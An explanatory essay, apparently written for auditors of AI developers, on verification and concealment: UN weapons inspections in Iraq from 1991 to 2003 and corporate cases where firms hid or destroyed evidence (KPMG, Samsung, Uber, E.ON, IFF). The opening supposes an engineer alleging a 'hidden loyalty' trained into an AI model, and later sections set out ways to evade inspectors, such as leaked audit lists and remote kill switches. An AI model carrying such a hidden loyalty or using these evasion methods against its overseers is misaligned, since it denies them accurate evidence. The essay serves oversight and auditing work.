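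An investigator can apply the same checks to anyone who reports from inside a secretive organization. She should find out whether the person's job would have let him see what he describes, and separate what he saw from what he assumed. She should ask at least one question whose answer she already knows, and avoid suggesting figures for him to agree with. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and says that its leaders trained a hidden loyalty into a model. His account is more useful if he can name the training run and the colleagues who worked on it, because others can check those facts.

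The auditor also has to apply the same standard to testimony that clears the accused. Curveball's accusation and Kamel's denial each came from a single man without documents to prove it, and in 2003 the US government believed the accusation.

### Kamel's return

In Jordan, Kamel called for Saddam's overthrow and asked the Iraqi opposition to unite under his leadership, but it ignored him. He had overseen Iraq's arms industry and, according to The Independent, the massacre of Shia Muslims in Najaf and Kerbala after the Gulf War, so Saddam's other enemies had little reason to accept him. In February 1996 he was waiting for an answer from Baghdad. About twelve hours before he left Jordan, he spoke by telephone to a Jordanian journalist, who recorded the call. Kamel was excited, laughed often, praised Saddam and promised a last interview.

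Hussein Kamel and his brother returned to Iraq in February 1996 and were killed within days. Asia Times recounts that he had trusted his family's pleas and the government's assurances. The Iraqi government said that members of their own clan had killed them to restore the clan's honour, while Asia Times blames Saddam's secret services.

The inspectors lost a witness they had hardly begun to use. Ekéus had ended the interview by saying he hoped to meet Kamel again after his staff had studied the farm papers. In December his staff were still translating the most urgent ones, and every new document could have raised a question for Kamel. UNSCOM had no money, country or police force to protect anyone. Jordan kept Kamel physically safe, but he had no future there that he wanted, and he went back to the people who had most reason to kill him. Protecting a witness like him would have meant offering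 a life he could accept for as long as the inquiry might need him, and no one involved was responsible for doing that.

Hussein Kamel's death also gave other Iraqis a reason to keep quiet. They already knew what had happened to the relatives of the nuclear official who defected in 1991, and now they saw that even the president's son-in-law was not safe. When the note of his interview became public in 2003, governments argued over what he had meant and could no longer ask him.

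## The hunt for weapons that no longer existed, 1996 to 2003

Hussein Kamel told the inspectors in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, and he was almost certainly right. But UNSCOM could not rely on his word, because whoever had organised Iraq's four years of deception might still be at work. In November 1995, after Iraq had promised full cooperation, the inspectors learned of the smuggled gyroscopes that Kamel had not mentioned.

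In 1996 UNSCOM began to investigate who had hidden the weapons, while still looking for the weapons themselves. It used the term "concealment mechanism" for the people and procedures it was looking for. Inspectors could not trust any count of missiles or shells if a trained organisation was moving things out of their way, but gaps in the count would matter less if Iraq could show that it had disbanded that organisation.

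### The evidence for an organised cover-up

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had succeeded Rolf Ekéus as UNSCOM's chairman in 1997, presented the case to the Security Council in June 1998. His briefing, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, begins with the order to the Al Atheer bomb plant. UNSCOM had found the order among the chicken-farm papers. It is dated 4 April 1991, the day after the Council adopted Resolution 687 and two days before Iraq accepted it, and it passed on instructions from a "high-level Committee" on how to disguise the plant's work. An order from a committee is hard to reconcile with Iraq's claim that Kamel was to blame for the whole deception.

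Iraq's own admissions further undermined the story. In 1996 it acknowledged the committee of 30 June 1991, which Tariq Aziz chaired, although a year earlier its officials had claimed that Kamel kept the truth from Aziz.

UNSCOM also traced how the tools and parts for Scud engines had reached the villa of Major Izzadin al-Majid, Kamel's companion in Jordan. The major was an officer of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the president, and his superiors had ordered him to take in equipment held back from the secret destruction. The Guard collected it in March 1992, the same month Iraq told UNSCOM that it had already destroyed everything it had been hiding. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq about the villa, Iraq replied that Kamel had ordered the diversion and that the equipment came from Al Alam, a destruction site in a dry riverbed near Tikrit.

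Iraq said it had taken ten truckloads of missile-engine material to Al Alam. UNSCOM found that more than 100 vehicles had been there in the first week of July 1991. They stayed until 18 July, and destruction at the site did not begin until 22 July. Iraq denied that the larger convoy had existed. Inspectors searched government and security offices around Tikrit and found no paperwork on any movement of that size. But they learned that convoys run by the Special Security Organization could pass checkpoints without papers, so the lack of records did not show whether Iraq's denial was true. UNSCOM never established what the other vehicles had carried.

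All this is strong evidence that Iraq's leaders organised the concealment in 1991 and used the president's own security forces to carry it out. The evidence that the mechanism continued after the summer of 1995 was much weaker. One of the better documents turned up in March 1998. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation* (1998) describes it as a record of a February 1993 meeting at a factory that had made missile launchers, where the staff undertook to move their official documents to "alternative sites" and destroy the "soiled" ones. Iraq had sworn that the factory gave up all its papers in 1991. But even this document predated Kamel's defection by two and a half years, and the briefing described the evidence added by the later searches as "circumstantial".

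### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Butler gave the Council a chart of what Iraq had declared in 1991 and what it had kept back:

| Type of weapon | Declared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| "Special" warheads, for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
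| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

Iraq had thus hidden about two-thirds of its missile force and more than half of its chemical munitions, and it claimed to have destroyed them unilaterally in 1991. Aziz explained the sequence to Butler at a Baghdad meeting broadcast on Iraqi television (*Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*). He said the cease-fire had looked unstable in the spring of 1991, so Iraq kept some weapons in case the war resumed. By July it felt safer, destroyed them and decided to admit this later, when tempers had cooled. He did not mention that inspectors had caught Iraq moving the magnets shortly before the destruction.

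Iraq told the Security Council in November 1997 that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded" because it had not expected to have to prove it. Crews blew up missiles and buried the wreckage in the desert, melted parts in foundries and threw gyroscope components into rivers. After Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992, crews secretly dug up some of the wreckage and melted it to hide how close the country had come to building its own missiles.

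An inspector who arrives after the destruction can only weigh what is left. UNSCOM expected about 100 tonnes of engine parts at Al Alam and could account for 12. Late in 1997, Iraq said it had dug up the rest in 1992 and melted it. UNSCOM then looked for the ingots from this and other melts, expecting about 200 tonnes of metal, and verified 50. Iraq said some of the material had gone into rivers and canals, which UNSCOM could not check. These explanations were probably true in outline, since nobody has ever found the missing parts. But Iraq offered each one only after the previous one had failed, as it might also have done if it were lying.

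Iraq had also tampered with the wreckage, papers and witnesses that it would have needed to support a true account. In 1992 it scattered pieces of conventional warheads at the sites where it claimed to have destroyed the 45 special ones, and it cited them as evidence until February 1998. When inspectors found fragments of special warheads at a place that Iraq had not listed, officials said that a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Iraq presented a document stating that 15 warheads had reached a site on 8 July 1991 and been destroyed there the next day, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. For six years it also coached its staff to say that they had destroyed some launchers in July 1991, then admitted that they had done so in October. Butler acknowledged that other parts of Iraq's account had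 checked out.

UNSCOM's final report, which the United Nations published in January 1999, lists what was still open. These are some of the main items:

| Item | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | It had dropped a stated number in the wars of the 1980s | A document that inspectors found in July 1998 gave a figure about 6,000 lower |
| Mustard-gas shells | It had lost 550 shortly after the Gulf War | No trace of them; a dozen similar shells found in 1997–98 held mustard of 94 to 97% purity |
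| R-400 aircraft bombs | It had destroyed more than 1,000, including 157 filled with germs or toxins | About 500 were too badly broken to count |
| Home-made missiles | It had destroyed the army's seven | No remains |
| Scud propellant | It had destroyed over 500 tonnes | Iraq supplied no inventory |
| VX | It had made 3.9 tonnes and never put any into weapons | Warhead fragments carried chemicals that VX leaves as it decays |

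The document on chemical bombs was the most troubling because it undermined Iraq's count of the bombs it had used, which inspectors needed to work out how many remained. If Iraq had dropped 6,000 fewer bombs than it said, it should have had 6,000 more left in 1991. Inspectors found the document at air force headquarters, but the Iraqis took it out of the chief inspector's hands.

UNSCOM's experts judged that a handful of Scuds filled with VX or dried anthrax would be enough to threaten Iraq's neighbours. Inspectors searching a whole country had little hope of ruling out so small a number.

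At the August 1998 talks Aziz demanded that Butler tell the Council that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler answered that he was "not permitted to make disarmament by declaration", although he thought the missile and chemical files were nearly ready to close. Aziz told him that every further day of UNSCOM's work meant more suffering for Iraqis under the embargo. The final report records that Iraq wanted UNSCOM either to show that Iraq still had weapons or to clear it. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and putting the burden of proof on the inspectors would have made serious mistakes likely. The weapons were in fact gone, as Aziz claimed, but Butler had no basis for saying so.

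### Searching the president's guards

The concealment investigation led UNSCOM to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, because these organizations had hidden the equipment in 1991. They also protected Saddam Hussein from assassins and from his own army. To learn how the Guard had moved missile parts, inspectors had to enter its barracks, question its officers and read its records. The information they gathered would also have interested anyone planning a coup.

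Iraq kept turning the teams away, and between June 1996 and November 1998 the Security Council passed at least five resolutions over its conduct. Under a compromise Ekéus reached in Baghdad in June 1996, Iraq could treat a site as "sensitive". The team then had to wait outside for a senior Iraqi official, and normally only four inspectors went in. Four people are enough to look for a missile in a barracks, but too few to search its offices before someone removes a file. Hans Blix later said he found it hard to understand why Iraq had quibbled over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty.

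The presidential sites caused a larger crisis. Late in 1997 Iraq declared Saddam's palace compounds closed to inspectors, and the United States and Britain prepared to bomb. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz in February 1998. A special group of inspectors and senior diplomats appointed by Annan would enter eight listed presidential sites, and Iraq promised immediate and unrestricted access to all other sites. On the first visits, that spring, the teams walked through more than a thousand buildings and found them largely bare of papers and computers. Iraq had had weeks to clear them, and any government expecting foreigners in its president's offices would have removed the files, whatever they contained.

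UNSCOM told the Council that its inspections of suspected concealment sites had been inconclusive and done considerable political damage. Scott Ritter, the former American marine who led many of them, recalls that his team's theme song was U2's "I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For".

### Spies on the inspection teams

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it used intelligence from governments, some of which wanted Saddam overthrown. In an essay that ZNetwork republished, Ritter writes that the CIA ran a support office for the inspectors in Bahrain. He also claims that in the summer of 1996 the CIA used paramilitary officers on an UNSCOM team to assist a failed coup against Saddam, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

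By 1997 Ritter had run out of leads. British intelligence asked him to help recruit a Special Republican Guard officer he had questioned about concealment. With Butler's approval, Ritter inspected the man's office again, bringing a British intelligence officer. Ritter kept the man's colleagues busy while the British officer assessed whether to leave instructions for making contact. In return, the British promised to pass on anything useful about weapons, but they would not say whether they had recruited him.

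Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that Washington and the Security Council were not backing the inspectors, and later campaigned against the war. His charge against the CIA rests largely on his word. In the British episode, he had used a United Nations inspection as cover for a spy, and that account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

In January 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to place listening equipment in Iraq, and Kelley's account of the planted sensors supports those reports. Iraq had suspected this kind of spying for years. It was intercepting the inspectors' supposedly secure calls and faxes, and by early 1998 at the latest it knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. So even a Guard commander with no weapons to hide had good reason to keep the inspectors out of his barracks.

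### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August 1998, two days after Butler's meeting with Aziz, and with monitoring at the end of October. In November, under threat of bombing, it agreed to cooperate again. A month later UNSCOM tried to inspect a ruling Baath Party building in Baghdad, where a British agent had reported hidden missile components. Iraq obstructed the visit, Butler reported to the Council that Iraq was not cooperating, and the inspectors left on 16 December. The United States and Britain began air and missile strikes that night. They hit palaces and security headquarters as well as suspected weapons plants, which probably did not reassure Iraqis who thought the inspectors had been choosing targets.

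Ritter visited the party building in September 2002 while making a documentary. The agent's report was wrong about important details of the building's layout, and Ritter doubts that an inspection would have found anything.

By then UNSCOM had also lost the political backing it depended on. Hatt (2001), a British member of its advisory commission, describes in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* how UNSCOM's work deteriorated once the Security Council showed that it was divided, because a state has less to fear from defying inspectors who lack political backing. Regular reports and private briefings had not preserved that backing.

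### UNMOVIC's sixteen weeks

Blix came out of retirement to lead UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. It accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. Its inspections began in November 2002 under the threat of invasion, and Ritter counts 750 inspections at 550 sites.

Blix summed up the results in a June 2003 interview with Pomper and Kerr, *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*. Iraq never denied his teams access. They visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested and found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. They also found 12 chemical warheads, and later about four more, all empty. At the time, he had wondered whether the warheads were part of a larger hidden stockpile or remnants of one that had long since ceased to exist. By June he leaned towards the second explanation.

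On 16 January 2003 a tip led inspectors to the Baghdad home of Faleh Hassan Hamza, a scientist who had worked on enriching uranium with lasers in the 1980s. British intelligence was so worried about leaks that it wanted its reports carried into Iraq by hand, and two inspectors had flown to New York to be briefed in a secure room. The team waited outside the house for hours while minders fetched Hamza from work, but still found about 3,000 documents in a wooden box in an upstairs cupboard. Blix told the Iraqis that the find suggested they had not declared everything. Colin Powell called such documents "dramatic confirmation" of his case. But the papers concerned old work, and Blix never learned whether the state had placed them in private houses or Hamza had taken his work home. Hamza said that an inspector had offered to take him and his wife out of Iraq so that he could speak freely. He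 refused, and complained to the press of "mafia tactics".

After these finds Iraq appointed commissions to look for other warheads and documents. Blix thought this would let officials hand things over without losing face, but the inspectors received almost nothing. There was probably little left to hand over, though an observer in February 2003 could have taken the meager results as defiance.

Anthrax was the weapon Blix came closest to alleging that Iraq still had, because he had strong indications that Iraq had not destroyed all its stock in 1991. He went through the evidence with his scientists, decided that it was not compelling and did not make the allegation. He had also warned repeatedly against treating "not accounted for" as "existing". Governments that wanted the embargo to continue needed only for weapons to be unaccounted for, but the case for an invasion rested largely on the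 claim that they existed.

Better proof might not have prevented the war, which began before Blix could certify that Iraq had no banned weapons. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and from terrorists who might obtain them. The other holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case certification from Blix would have changed little.

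### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, took over the search after the invasion. Unlike earlier inspectors, it worked after the government had fallen, with open archives and many officials in custody. Its first head was David Kay, who had led the car-park raids of 1991. He resigned in January 2004 and told the US Senate, "we were almost all wrong". Charles Duelfer succeeded him, and the group published its main report that autumn.

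The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production, and that its nuclear programme had ended the same year. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its germ weapons in 1991 and 1992, but the group wrote that it lacked the evidence to document this completely. Even with the country under occupation, nobody could reconstruct the destruction, because it had left no records. Saddam had hoped to revive the weapons programmes once the embargo ended, but the group found no formal plan to do so.

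American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, all dating from the 1980s. Many were corroded, and some injured the soldiers who handled them. A disorganised Iraqi army had mislaid them, which suggests that some of the "lost" items in UNSCOM's tables really were lost. The finds also show that searchers can miss thousands of weapons and still be right that there is no arsenal.

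The war only partly vindicated the inspectors. The nuclear inspectors had been right that there was no revived programme, but UNMOVIC never said that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. On 6 March 2003 it completed a long working document on unresolved disarmament questions, and Blix said in June that he would not have been surprised if the Americans had found something. Inspectors who decline to conclude either way cannot claim that the outcome proved them right. Their record of finding hidden weapons was also modest. Blix noted that UNSCOM had hardly ever found something that Iraq was really concealing, and that nearly all the weapons it destroyed came from sites or stocks that Iraq had declared.

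Inspections contributed to Iraq's disarmament. Fear of discovery was one reason Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991, and UNSCOM then supervised the destruction of most of the rest. But a state can be disarmed without anyone being able to certify it, and in Iraq the embargo and eventually the war depended on that certification.

### Why a disarmed government kept obstructing

The best-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* traces this explanation to his interrogation by George Piro, an FBI agent assigned in part to find out why the Americans had misjudged him. After weeks of questioning, Saddam let slip that he feared an Iranian invasion. Piro concluded that he had given up his weapons but wanted Iran to be unsure whether he still had them. Blix had speculated similarly in 2003, but he thought it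 peculiar that anyone would keep up such a mystique until an army occupied his country.

The evidence that Saddam was bluffing about still having weapons is weaker than is often assumed. It rests heavily on what he told his interrogator after his capture, when he may have wanted his defeat to look like the result of a clever strategy. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, reports no new evidence of a bluff. Iraqi television also broadcast Aziz's demand that Butler certify Iraq as free of weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to keep an enemy guessing. Fear of Iran may have played some part, but the records show that Iraq's leaders were far more concerned with ending the embargo.

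Saddam's concern for his own safety better explains Iraq's behavior from 1996 to 1998. He had reason to worry, because UNSCOM was investigating his bodyguards while the CIA was plotting with Iraqi officers to overthrow him. On this view, Iraq kept inspectors out of Guard barracks and palaces to protect him, and would have done so whether or not weapons were inside. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds support for this explanation mainly later in the decade, especially after 1998, when Washington made clear that it wanted Saddam removed. It also fits the easier access inspectors had in 2002 and 2003, since UNMOVIC did not hunt for a concealment mechanism, though the threat of invasion may have mattered more. But personal security cannot explain why Iraq scattered false warhead fragments in 1992 or invented the farmer.

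Those lies make more sense if officials were afraid to correct what they had said before. Braut-Hegghammer points out that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. She attributes this partly to principal-agent problems, which arise when a leader cannot fully control the people who carry out his orders. A subordinate who had lied on orders for years had to judge whether Saddam really wanted the truth now, and what would happen to him if telling it caused trouble.

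The Iraq Survey Group learned that in 1991 Iraqi staff had poured out some anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces. The scientist in charge of the germ programme had never told the UN, for fear of how Saddam would react. Blix had nearly accused Iraq of still possessing anthrax, partly because the people who knew what had happened to it were too frightened to say.

Each correction also raised new questions. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes at length from a book by Gudrun Harrer, a historian of the nuclear inspections. She gives the example of a machine for making centrifuge parts. If Iraq had declared it after the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, they would have asked what else was missing. Because Iraq had admitted only what the inspectors would find anyway, nobody believed it when it tried to be more open after 1995. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run the enrichment programme, wrote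 that "one cover-up led to another, and another".

*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but objects that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Iraqi leaders doubted that any amount of honesty would end the embargo, so they had little reason to risk a damaging confession. The American government gave them grounds for this doubt by signalling that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam did. As early as August 1991, he complained to his advisers that he had given everything up and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

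Pride was another reason for Iraq's limited cooperation. The chief minder for the chemical sector told Blix so, and Blix thought the Iraqis had decided to obey the resolutions to the letter and no further. Hatt observes more generally that states find outside inspection irritating even when they have done nothing wrong.

These explanations can all be partly true, since they cover different years and different kinds of obstruction. Each gives a country without weapons a reason to behave as if it had them. In February 2003, Powell played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers to the Security Council as proof of a cover-up. War on the Rocks reports that Iraqi records later showed the government was worried that inspectors might find residue from a long-defunct programme and misread it.

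### What a refusal proves

An inspector at a locked gate has to decide how much the lock should change his mind. Suppose that before he arrived he thought it equally likely that the site was hiding weapons or not. Suppose also that a guilty party would refuse entry 90% of the time. He still cannot say what the refusal means until he knows how often an innocent party would refuse. If that rate is *r*, the probability that the party is hiding something after a refusal is

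*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × r)*

With these invented figures the results are:

| How often the innocent refuse | Probability of hiding after a refusal | Probability of hiding after free entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If innocent parties almost always open the gate, a refusal is close to proof of guilt. If they refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises the inspector's estimate of guilt only from 50% to 60%, and if they refuse as often as the guilty, he learns nothing from it. Iraq was much closer to the last case because of the fear of assassination, the spies on the inspection teams and the officials trapped by old lies, but Western governments in 2002 reasoned as if it were the first.

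Counting refusals does not solve the problem. Ten refusals at the 60% rate would raise the probability above 98% if they were independent. But if all ten followed from one standing order to protect the president, the last nine would add almost no evidence to the first.

Iraq's history of lying also does little to change this. It justified starting from a higher figure than 50%. But an inspector who started at 80% would reach only about 86% after a refusal at the 60% rate, so nearly all his confidence would come from Iraq's past conduct. That history also made innocent obstruction more likely, because people who had lied in 1991 had reason to keep inspectors away from proof of their lies, even after the weapons were gone.

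An investigator can make refusals more informative by removing the innocent reasons for them. In Iraq that would have meant keeping intelligence officers off the teams, asking for the records of the 1991 destruction before the bodyguards' files, promising protection to officials who corrected an old lie, and making a credible offer to lift the embargo in return for a full account. UNSCOM could have done the first two itself, but only Saddam could protect his officials and only the Security Council could lift the embargo. UNMOVIC did keep its distance from the intelligence agencies, and Iraq did not refuse it access to any building, though by then an army was assembling in Kuwait.

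## Companies that hid or destroyed evidence during inspections

Some companies have hidden or destroyed evidence during inspections, even though courts can send their managers to prison and they have no soldiers to trap inspectors in a car park as Iraq's did. Court rulings, regulators' findings and leaked company records describe several cases in enough detail to compare them with Iraq. These companies were suspected of less dangerous activities than making anthrax, but like an AI developer, they kept much of the evidence on their own computers.

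### KPMG's advance lists

The accounting firm KPMG found out in advance which of its audits would be inspected, much as Iraq had learned where inspectors were going by bugging their hotel rooms. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of each large firm's audits of listed companies and keeps the sample secret until it notifies the firm. Its 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before.

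KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what followed. Sweet arrived in May 2015 with a hard drive of confidential planning documents, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB meant to inspect that year. He testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his pay cheque came from.

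The 2015 list was of little use to KPMG because the firm had already locked the working papers of all but two of the audits on it. The next list came earlier, in March 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, telephoned a friend at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had signed its reports on them, but its rules gave staff 45 days after each report to finish assembling the file. Over the next few weeks senior staff reviewed the papers of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions to the teams responsible. One partner hid the purpose by telling colleagues that the review covered all 35 banks in a routine monitoring programme.

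The PCAOB then found nothing to criticise in how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where it had often criticised the firm. It even called two of the audits Sweet had reviewed examples of especially good work. One of the partners worried that if the lists stopped coming, the firm would struggle to explain why its results had got worse again.

After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work at six. Ten banks is a small sample, and inspectors who have just been deceived may look harder, but the contrast with the original inspections is strong evidence that the warning had changed the results. UNSCOM rarely had such a comparison, because when its teams found an empty building, they usually could not inspect a similar site that Iraq had not been warned about.

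Early in 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits, and Sweet warned one of the partners in charge of them. The partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached management, and KPMG told the PCAOB, whose inspectors had not uncovered the leak themselves. According to JD Supra's *The KPMG Debacle*, when the firm's lawyers contacted Sweet and the colleague who took Wada's calls, both began deleting emails and destroying documents.

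The same SEC order gives a reason not to count on such a colleague. KPMG auditors at every level shared answers to the firm's internal training exams. Some also lowered the passing score by altering the web link to the exam server, and passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. Many people must have known about the sharing, but nobody reported it to the firm's ethics hotline before KPMG began to investigate.

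KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to check its controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The PCAOB later fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022). Wada and a former KPMG executive were convicted of wire fraud in 2019, a charge that required the stolen information to be property. After an appeals court ruled in a separate 2022 case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans was not government property, prosecutors conceded that their evidence no longer supported the convictions (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023). A judge vacated them in February 2024.

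KPMG's most practical reform was to lock its electronic working papers within two business days of each audit report instead of 45 days, which makes a leaked list of the audits to be inspected much less useful because the firm can no longer edit the files.

### Servers under a factory floor

In 2018 South Korea's securities watchdog notified Samsung Biologics, a contract drug manufacturer in the Samsung group, of suspected accounting fraud. When prosecutors raided a plant, they found computer servers and several notebooks hidden under the floor, according to Fierce Pharma's *Samsung execs face jail for destroying evidence in Biogen JV fraud probe*. In December 2019 a Seoul court convicted eight Samsung employees of destroying evidence and sentenced three Samsung Electronics executives to up to two years in prison. City A.M.'s *Samsung executives jailed over destruction of evidence in fraud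 case* puts the alleged fraud at $3.9 billion and says it was suspected to be part of a plan to secure the founding family's control of the group.

The hidden servers resemble the missile-engine tools that an Iraqi major stored at his villa. In both cases people kept incriminating material instead of destroying it, presumably because they expected to need it again, so a search could still find it.

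Asia Business Daily's *Former Samba CEO Kim Tae-han acquitted in first trial on embezzlement charges* reported on a later trial of more senior people. In February 2024, a court found a vice president of Samsung Biologics guilty of ordering the destruction and gave him a suspended one-year sentence. The court said group executives appeared to have "systematically decided to delete" material before the prosecutors arrived, but it acquitted the former chief executive. Prosecutors had said the deletion was planned at an emergency meeting in May 2018, and the court found that account unnatural and the witnesses unreliable.

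The court also refused to consider backup servers holding 18 terabytes of data, ruling that prosecutors had seized them illegally in raids in May 2019. The servers from under the floor were probably among them. Prosecutors also lost their main case, in which they accused Lee Jae-yong, the chairman of Samsung Electronics, of fraud in the merger that strengthened his control of the group, and treated the accounts of Samsung Biologics as part of the alleged fraud. A district court acquitted him in 2024, an appeal court agreed, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecutors' last appeal on 17 July 2025, as the Associated Press' *South Korea's top court upholds acquittal of Samsung's Lee* (2025) reports. *Samsung chief acquitted, ending nine-year legal ordeal* adds that the Supreme Court also upheld the exclusion of key evidence, including a company server.

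South Korean courts have punished people for hiding evidence of an alleged fraud, but no court found that the fraud happened. The prosecutors may have lost because much of their evidence was destroyed or inadmissible, or there may have been no crime and staff hid records that were merely embarrassing or easy to misread. The verdicts do not settle which explanation is right, just as Iraq's obstruction did not settle whether it still had weapons.

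Unlike UN inspectors, South Korean prosecutors could have evidence excluded if they searched beyond the limits of a warrant, which happened in another Samsung case. In 2018, during a bribery investigation, they found external hard drives hidden in the underground car park of Samsung Electronics' headquarters. The drives held documents describing a campaign against trade unions. Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Union Chairman Sanghoon Lee 'Not Guilty'* reports that the Supreme Court found the seizure had gone beyond the area the warrant covered, and one senior defendant went free.

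A hidden server is particularly hard to seize lawfully, because investigators cannot know what is on it until they read it, but a warrant usually limits them to a named matter. Auditors whose work might lead to a prosecution need to decide beforehand how they will handle files outside that matter, or their best evidence may be unusable in court.

### Uber's disconnected offices

In July 2022 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the *Uber Files*, based on leaked internal records from Uber. The *Uber Files* describes a "kill switch" that executives could use during a raid to cut an office's computers off from the company's servers, blocking access to the records officials had come for. ICIJ lists raids in France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium and India among those where Uber used it.

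The raids resemble the 1998 inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, where the teams got in but found the offices almost bare after Iraq had had weeks to clear them. Uber could cut an office's connection with one command, which someone could give from another country after the raid had started, so a team could not prevent it by entering the building faster.

But cutting the connection left the records intact on the company's servers. An authority with power over the company, or over whoever ran the servers, could in principle have demanded them, whereas the papers Iraq burned had no second copy. Raiding an office is therefore the wrong way to collect records held elsewhere, and investigators would do better to find out first where the records are and who else can produce them.

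The leak exposed the practice years after the raids. Uber acknowledged past "missteps" and said the resulting scrutiny had led several senior executives to leave in 2017, before its current chief executive took over. When ICIJ published *Frequently asked questions about the Uber Files*, it was unclear whether the disclosures would lead to any new investigation.

Inspectors can also miss records because nobody will explain the company's systems to them. In December 2025 the European Commission spent four days searching the Dublin premises of the shopping platform Temu for evidence of foreign subsidies. The Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*, issued in July 2026, accuses the company of failing to comply with basic requests, including for information on the computer systems it uses in the EU. These findings are preliminary, and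 Temu (2026) denies them, saying it "cooperated fully".

### A seal and a telephone

European Commission inspections often last several days, so inspectors seal rooms overnight to stop anyone from removing documents. In May 2006, inspectors at the Munich premises of the energy company E.ON Energie returned one morning to find that someone had tampered with a seal. The company blamed the seal's age, vibrations, or a cleaner's use of an aggressive product. Mondaq's *Court of Justice of the European Union upholds EUR 38 million fines* reports that the EU's General Court rejected all of these explanations.

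Iraq had offered similar explanations, such as the farmer who supposedly reburied warhead fragments, and UNSCOM could only note its disbelief. The European Commission could fine E.ON €38 million without showing that anyone had removed a document, because negligently breaking a seal is itself an offence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-89/11 P E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012) confirmed the fine. E.ON complained that the lower court had reversed the burden of proof. The judges disagreed because the Commission had first assembled evidence that the seal was broken, and E.ON then had to produce evidence to the contrary (summarised in Agence Europe's *Court confirms €38 million fine for E.ON* (2012)).

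Iraq had to account for every banned weapon it had ever owned, while E.ON only had to explain what happened to one adhesive seal on one night. An innocent company has a reasonable chance of doing that, for example with a guard's log or a camera recording.

In March 2023 the European Commission inspected companies in the fragrance industry, including International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). After learning of the inspection, a senior IFF employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains that forensic specialists found signs of the deletion on the phone and recovered the messages. IFF immediately admitted the deletion and helped to restore the data the same day. The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of the company's turnover, then halved it to €15.9 million for this cooperation.

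UNSCOM never learned what had burned in the Irrigation Ministry's incinerator in 1996. The IFF employee also tried to destroy evidence during an inspection, by deleting messages exchanged with a competitor. But deleted messages can leave traces, and the other person in the conversation usually has a copy. The competitor's phone was a source of evidence outside IFF's control, as the sellers of Iraq's growth medium had been outside Iraq's.

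### What the law adds

The UN inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but Iraqi soldiers controlled the gates. Police with a search warrant can enter a company by force without its consent. The company's guards can delay them, but doing so may be a crime, and no company can hold out for 17 days as the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad did in 1992.

Companies, unlike Iraq, also have duties to preserve records. In the EU, a company must take all appropriate measures to preserve evidence once the Commission notifies it of an inspection. The duty extends beyond the company's own devices. VBB (2026) reports that the General Court confirmed in 2026 that the Commission may require a business to hand over messages on personal devices that staff use for work. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation normally has to tell its staff to stop deleting relevant records,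 an instruction known as a litigation hold.

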